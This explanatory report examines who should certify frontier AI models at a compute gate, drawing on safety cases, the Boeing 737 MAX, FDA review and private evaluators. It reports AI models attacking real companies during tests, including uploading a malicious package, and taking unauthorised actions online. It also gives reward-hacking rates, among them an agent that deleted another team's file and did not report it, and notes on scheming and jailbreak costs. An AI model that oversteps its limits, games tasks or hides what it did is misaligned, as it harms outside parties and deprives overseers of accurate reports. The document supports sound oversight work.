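# Who certifies a frontier AI model at a compute gate: developers, private evaluators, national institutes or an international body

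## What is certified at a compute gate, and which jobs does it involve?

A compute gate is a limit on the computing power used to train an AI model, which developers may not exceed until somebody has approved the safety evidence from models of the current size. The idea comes from proposals to halt work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and later let it resume in steps. Gate certification is the whole process of testing, review and signature that lets a developer pass the gate. As of December 2026, no binding international gate exists, and most testing of frontier models is voluntary for developers.

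Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of training runs, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs perhaps 4×10^14 useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would have to run continuously for nine or ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

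The reasons for using compute as a trigger are mostly practical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five: frontier models require it, the data centres that supply it are big enough to notice, chips cannot be copied the way data or algorithms can, inspectors can count operations, and very few companies control the supply (TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a developer can estimate the compute before training starts. This matters even more for a gate, because anyone with the plan for a run can work out roughly how many FLOP it will take before there is a model whose skills can be tested.

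Crossing a compute threshold suggests that a model may need scrutiny, but does not measure how dangerous it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute thresholds as an initial filter for finding models of potential concern, and rejects them as a criterion for acceptable risk. The law has also used them as a filter. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and imposes extra duties on its developer. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, imposed reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP. A developer that crosses one of these legal thresholds can continue its work while it meets the duties, whereas at a compute gate it must stop and wait for certification.

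### How the limit would rise

Suppose a halt caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. Models trained within that limit go through tests, reviewers judge the evidence, and if the verdict is good, whoever holds the authority raises the limit to 10^27 FLOP. The cycle then repeats at the new limit. At Epoch AI's reported growth rate, a tenfold increase in training compute would ordinarily take about seventeen months.

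The forum proposal *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* gives this process fixed dates. Companies register their training plans in advance, including how they expect the model to behave and what would make them stop the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the size limit. It treats all models that arrive by 30 June as if they had arrived together, so finishing earlier gives no advantage. On 31 December it approves the models that pass. If none pass, it delays the next increase until some do.

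In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Anthony Aguirre sets a cap of 10^27 FLOP with no timetable, which holds until states agree to lift it. A new international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could raise the cap if it judged that safe (Aguirre suggests a standard near provable safety) or lower it as better algorithms achieve more with each operation. Earlier plans also allowed for lowering the limit. *Taking control* (2023), for example, gave an international body the job of updating its moratorium threshold as new techniques appeared.

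The halt ends in steps because chips keep arriving while training is paused. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while its compute keeps growing. Once the lab resumes, it moves through each later range of capability faster than it would have without the pause, so it spends less time at each dangerous level. In the model, this benefit outweighs the extra exposure during the pause only if the pause begins before month 12.8. The favourable result also assumes that the hazard of each advance grows only in proportion to its speed. If hazard grows faster than that, the catch-up could add risk. A limit that rises tenfold at a time restricts how far the lab can catch up before another review.

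### Where the limits would sit

The proposals differ widely here. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them, and only four name a compute threshold: a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours a long halt; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a design for a global "Pause Button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's proposal.

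| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Monitoring or licence above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The caps in these plans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The lowest would forbid training runs more than one five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's, while the highest would allow a run twice as large as Grok 4's. Moving from 10^26 to 10^27 would therefore be a major relaxation of the ban under two of the plans, but the other two would already allow a licensed developer to do it.

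Low caps are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect facilities with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is deliberately hiding them. But a hundred H100s fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre shipping container, and by the same rough arithmetic, they could exceed 10^24 FLOP in nine or ten months.

Recent news has made the compute threshold harder to choose. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, says that in December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted that the figure includes the later stages of training and called it very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another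 user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". That seems right, but a gate at 10^26 would still have missed most of that year's releases from Anthropic, a leading developer.

Developers can also deliberately stay below a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller, already trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using far more compute when the model runs. All the legal regimes it surveys count only training compute.

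People also disagree about which compute to count. The training compute figures in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* cover the final run but not the experiments before it. Aguirre would also count data preparation and fine-tuning, and for a distilled model (one that learns from a larger model's output) he would add the compute used to train the larger model. Under his rule, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train on the output of a 10^26 FLOP model counts as 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the gate's threshold. Whichever rule applies, regulators currently have to trust the developer's number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking it.

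Some people would therefore define the gate by measures other than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, together with other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. This would amount to a voluntary gate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss has its own drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve problems.

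This argument over units has little bearing on who certifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, similarly says that the choice of threshold makes no significant difference to how its audits should work. Even if states settle on a measure, a step and a standard for passing, somebody still has to apply them.

### Testing, reviewing, signing

That work divides into three jobs. The first is testing the models of the current step. The second is reviewing the evidence and judging whether it supports the claim that going further is safe. The third is signing off, which means making the binding decision to open the gate.

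Older industries already split the work roughly this way, using a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The developer prepares it, an internal or external party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator then decides. The developer must make the case because everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate, and the reviewer and decision-maker can be the same body.

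Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case might contain for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly risk of an event that kills at least a thousand people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, expert opinion on where the dangerous capabilities begin, and a report from outside red-teamers, people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses. Testing is therefore part of the developer's preparation rather than a separate stage, but the developer need not do all of it.

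Splitting the jobs does not by itself make anyone independent. Buhl and colleagues also describe an internal version, in which one team at the company writes the safety case, another evaluates it and senior management decides. They report that critics think safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, though there is little empirical evidence either way.

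At a gate, the argument also has to extrapolate further than it does for a product launch, because the evidence comes from existing models and the permission covers untrained models up to ten times larger. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows a buffer for further training of about 10% of the original compute, after which the developer must write a new safety case. A step from 10^26 to 10^27 adds about ninety times as much compute as that buffer allows. *Rolling Thresholds* explicitly assumes that progress is smooth enough for tests designed around one level of model to judge the next level well. If that assumption fails, even an honest certificate could be of very little use.

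Proposals also differ on who may use the permission. Under *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, the limit rises for every company with a registered plan once some models have passed, so a careful developer's success can raise the limit for a careless rival. *Certified Safe* (2024) instead ties approval to the individual project, so a developer that intends to train above 10^26 FLOP must get that project certified. Evaluators' workload and developers' incentives differ considerably between the two schemes.

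Some current reviews of AI developers do not involve sign-off. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it was not deciding whether Anthropic could proceed. METR saw confidential evidence and stated its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal.

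### Who could do each job, and how to judge them

There are four candidates for each job. The first is the developer, which self-certifies if it tests its own model, judges the results and declares the gate passed. The second is an accredited evaluator, a private organisation that a public authority has recognised as fit to test or audit models. The third is a national institute, a government body with its own testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The fourth is an international body of the kind Aguirre wants, which would have to be built from scratch. The same candidate need not do all three jobs, and existing plans leave the division fairly open. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which include approval by some authority before training begins, but they leave aside who would run the controls.

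Four criteria help in choosing a certifier. One is competence, the ability to find out what a model can do. This includes elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance with tools, prompts, extra training and a generous computing budget. Buhl and colleagues think AI expertise naturally concentrates in the companies developing it, although several governments have set up institutes to catch up.

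Access is how much of the model and its surroundings the evaluator gets to see, from the ordinary chat interface to the full weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). At present developers largely set the terms, and they can presumably withdraw access they granted voluntarily. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams.

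A certifier has a conflict of interest if it gains from approving the model. The developer plainly does, but the problem isn't limited to developers. Reviewing a safety case takes judgement, and Buhl and colleagues warn that this leaves room for undue favours and that a regulator may come to rely on the industry for its knowledge of safety practice.

Trust between states matters because a gate works only if rival governments believe each other's certificates. The US and Chinese governments may each accept their own country's certificates but not the other's, however good the tests were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees some appeal in building verification into the chips because it may be hard to find a third-party auditor that all sides would trust. But its brief reports no consensus that such chips are feasible between states, with estimates ranging from two years' work to impossible.

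## Can a developer certify its own model?

Of the four candidates, only the developer already does all three jobs. Self-certification at a compute gate would let it continue doing them, but everyone else would have to take its word that the next step is safe.

### What the developer has that outsiders lack

Elicitation is the best argument for self-certification, because the developer has the weights, engineers and chips to do it on the day training ends. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, an outside team may need a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, just to repeat one of a developer's tests. These are often hard to get, and getting them may be impossible when a test relies on techniques the company cannot safely share. The obstacles are real, though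 an industry body has reason to stress them.

The developer also knows which models exist. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and reports that it had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. An evaluator who waits for companies to submit products would never have seen it. That would be a serious gap at a compute gate, because a company may use its strongest model mainly to help build the next one.

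A developer that certifies its own model also avoids giving an outside reviewer information that could help its rivals. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to METR's October assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

### Who decides inside the company

The Frontier Model Forum says its members typically work in two stages. An internal team tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Outside assessors can support either stage, but the forum does not want them to replace the company's own process.

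Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some redactions. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to guard the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

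Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, calls the capability bar very high. Roughly, the models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI must plausibly have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. As of mid-August the trust had not requested one, according to The Next Web.

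The policy does have some checks. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, management decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements, under stated conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

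Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are good enough, so it does not defend self-certification as the long-run answer.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this practice a legal duty. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law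 protects staff who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

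Neither law makes a developer wait for anyone's approval. A company that writes a weak framework and follows it faithfully has mostly complied. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. The law may not cover most recent models from a leading laboratory. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said, they fall below its definition of a frontier model.

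### Why a company would tend to pass itself

Waiting is expensive. Suppose a developer keeps 100,000 H100 chips ready for the next step, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in nine or ten months. If a chip costs $2 an hour, each idle day costs $4.8 million, and a month of extra testing costs nearly $150 million before the company counts a single lost customer. (It could put some of the chips to other work, so the true hardware cost would be lower.)

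Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic used to promise to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delaying when it has a clear lead, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. A binding gate would ease this worry, since every company would stop at the same limit. But if companies certified their own models, the first to certify would also be the first to train, and each would have reason to suspect the others of judging their own models too leniently.

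The company also chooses the tests. It benefits when its model does badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, and a half-hearted attempt to draw out a skill produces much the same result as the absence of the skill. Selective reporting makes this worse. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five, a company that tries three independent versions and reports the most favourable result will get a dangerous model cleared 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). This can happen without anyone lying, because engineers look harder for a flaw in the test when the result is worrying than when it is good.

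Finally, a company that writes its own thresholds can change them. Before its August report, Anthropic reworded its trigger for novel biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the trigger used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the same report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give such people significant help but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the new definitions replace simpler statements with more specific ones. At a compute gate, states could fix the standard in advance, but a self-certifying developer would still interpret it.

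Outside reviewers have found some of Anthropic's risk judgements too optimistic, though not far wrong. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A compute gate would depend on close calls like this. The terms of such reviews can also favour the company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

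Some failures have little to do with incentives. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so no routine review could have caught the gap. Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Its February report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic has since corrected the report's "very low" risk rating to "low", which would have been six months too late if the report had been a gate certificate.

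### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, a private evaluator, had supplied the test environments. In each exercise a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed.

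Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was there. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

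Meta and Google had similar trouble with the same evaluator. In early August, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access, CTV News reported. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Meta investigated the incident itself and promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during an exercise run by Irregular. The fictional target shared its name with a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two, and stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google contacted the victims and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

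These developers' knowledge of their models did not help them notice that their test environment was open to the internet. Irregular told the laboratories in late July about problems that, in Google's case, went back to May. But an outside evaluator had supplied the faulty set-up, so the episode gives little reason to hand certification to a contractor. Sabin quotes a source who said that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

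Anthropic deserves some credit for looking for incidents that the victims it reached had not detected, and for publishing what it found. But its first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. Its first diagnosis was also too lenient. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it thought that the models had misread the evidence in ways that suited their task and had acted recklessly, and that Anthropic had put too much weight on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

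Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so the company would have missed it even if it had certified Mythos 5 honestly. It has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts.

By contrast, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt that the break-ins did not require public disclosure and confirmed them in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. SB 53 would probably not have required Google to disclose them, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or a model that deceives its own developer.

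### How the Boeing 737 MAX got its certificate

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation software as a model for AI because strict documentation rules allow public authorities to audit that software. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of an authority leaving much of that work to the manufacturer.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long lacked the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, and the law lets it delegate this work. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked on the FAA's behalf that their own company's designs met the rules, while Boeing paid and managed them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

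Certification failed to catch the danger of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. In 2016 Boeing raised the largest movement MCAS could command in the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not send the FAA a safety assessment that reflected the change. The FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about the increase. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

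Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the outcome catastrophic. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found that four of Boeing's delegated staff knew this and that none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated staff who replied said they felt undue pressure. Boeing had commercial reasons to play down anything new in the cockpit. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training.

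Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's findings when they approved the MAX, but they stopped doing so after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that, while the FAA was still vouching for its safety. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Europe's regulator then insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, reviewed the design more broadly and ran its own flight tests. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and Europe in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. A state that accepted self-certificates from another state's AI companies would be taking a larger risk than these regulators did, with much less of a track record to rely on.

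Congress reformed delegation in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign safety advisers to these employees. Managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the controls without the pilot. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. In January 2020, even after the crashes, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department had judged that the delegation system was effective and should be improved rather than replaced.

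The FAA kept final sign-off on the 737 MAX but gave up so much of the review that it no longer knew what it was approving. A government that kept the final signature at a compute gate but left testing and review to the developer could end up in the same position. The 2020 remedies would also be harder to apply to frontier models, because most of what matters about such a model is new and regulators cannot easily single out its novel features for closer review.

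### The company runs the trials, the regulator checks the data

Drug approval divides the work differently. A company pays for and runs the trials of its own medicine, much as an AI developer tests its own model. But in the United States it must first send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. After the trials, the company submits data on individual patients as well as its own summary. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses, and inspectors visit trial sites to compare the data with the original medical records.

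Full data can greatly change the verdict. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared what the FDA knew about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. The FDA had judged about half of the registered trials positive (38 of 74), but 94% of the published trials looked positive, because most of the unfavourable ones were either unpublished or published as successes. The FDA could correct for this because it knew about the trials before anyone had seen the results.

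Inspections can also catch fraud, though the regulator may still misjudge the product. FDA inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, about 400 of roughly 24,000, and uncovered fraud that sent her to prison. The agency set the trial aside but approved the drug in 2004, relying largely on experience with it in other countries. After reports of severe liver damage, the agency withdrew two of the drug's three approved uses.

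For this to work with AI, developers would have to register their tests before running them and keep all the results, including those from abandoned tests. They would also need complete logs, which Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked for eleven months. The logs would have to be genuine too. METR spent six days on site investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Unlike a patient's blood pressure, a model's behaviour may also change because the model recognises a test.

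The volume of material is another obstacle. Anthropic's widened search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. No regulator could read that many by hand, so it would need its own AI reviewer, preferably one that the applicant had not built. Anthropic has already used its own model as a reviewer, having Mythos 5 review its August risk report. According to The Next Web, the review began with a note that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It also made several criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair, so such a review has some value, but a rival government would be unlikely to rely on it.

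The regulator would also need to repeat the decisive tests itself, which requires deep access to the model, and it would need enough time for the review. The FDA usually allows about ten months to review a standard application after accepting it. The *Rolling Thresholds* proposal allows six months between the deadline for submitting models and their approval.

Extrapolation remains the hardest problem, because the regulator at a compute gate approves models that haven't been trained yet, whereas the FDA approves the same drug that patients took in the trials. The closest parallel in medicine is the earliest stage of human testing, where doctors start with a low dose and review its effects before raising it, usually to no more than two or three times the previous dose. A gate that worked this way would rise in smaller steps than the tenfold increase from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and the regulator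 would need enough staff to review each step.

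## Can accredited private evaluators do it, and who should pay them?

A government without enough staff to review every model could license private organisations to do it, as governments already do for lifts, laboratories and medical devices. A public authority would set the outcome it wants, such as a limit on catastrophic risk. An accreditor would check that each evaluator has the skill and independence to judge whether a developer achieves that outcome, and the evaluator would then check the developer. The authority would have to supervise only a handful of evaluators and could let them choose their methods.

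Such a chain can fail undetected for years. The German firm TÜV Rheinland held official approval to certify medical devices for the European market, and from 1997 it certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The manufacturer paid for the audits, knew when the auditors were coming, and hid the cheap industrial silicone it was using. The auditors mostly checked documents rather than implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants.

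### Who tests frontier models now

Private evaluators in 2026 work without a licence of this kind. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

METR has worked at rival companies on the risk of losing control of a model. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident on site, and in May 2026 it published a broader Frontier Risk Report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites that report's point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. A certificate that covered only a set of weights would miss these risks. Apollo is itself a private evaluator and specialises in scheming, where a model covertly works against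 its developer. It adds that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

AVERI, the non-profit behind the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal, set out to develop standards for audits rather than conduct them. Its "AI Assurance Levels" grade how much confidence an audit can justify.

The most ambitious arrangement so far is a pilot at OpenAI. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests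 do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed, and sets its own priorities within that run.

Goodfire's part is harder to call an evaluation. It will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

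### What they may publish

Apollo will publish two reports on the pilot. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

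These terms resemble those of METR's October assessment of Anthropic. They protect an evaluator's right to state a conclusion but leave outsiders with little way to check it. A licensing authority could solve part of this problem by demanding the unredacted report, but a rival government would still have to take the conclusion on trust.

Evaluators that test only released products avoid the problem because they don't need the developer's permission. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and the company keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios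 in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Cheating rates vary widely, even among one company's models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated less, at 8.0% and 18.6%. A pass for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, and an evaluator at a compute gate should choose which models to test rather than accept the developer's pick.

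Gray Swan's public testing can't rank models that companies keep for internal use, and it has commercial ties. Gray Swan sells security products, and the tracker's changelog lists an Nvidia model's result under the name of one of them, Cygnet. The changelog also includes a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, so at least one developer may have contributed to a test that ranks developers.

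### How hard did they try?

OpenAI published guidance on third-party evaluations on 29 May 2026. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, summarises it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. According to that summary, a model's performance depends on the tools, software, memory and budget an evaluator gives it, so testing the model alone is like crash-testing an engine instead of a car. OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, but the point is right. It makes accreditation harder, because two competent, honest evaluators could test the same weights with different budgets and reach opposite verdicts.

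Gray Swan's figures show how much the budget can matter. In its test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be well below that, but the 1.4% figure alone does not show that the safeguard is strong.

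In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, another private evaluator, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. In July, the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. An accreditor could require every certificate to state the tools, time and money used in the tests, and could set a minimum for each. Otherwise an evaluator could win business by testing less thoroughly.

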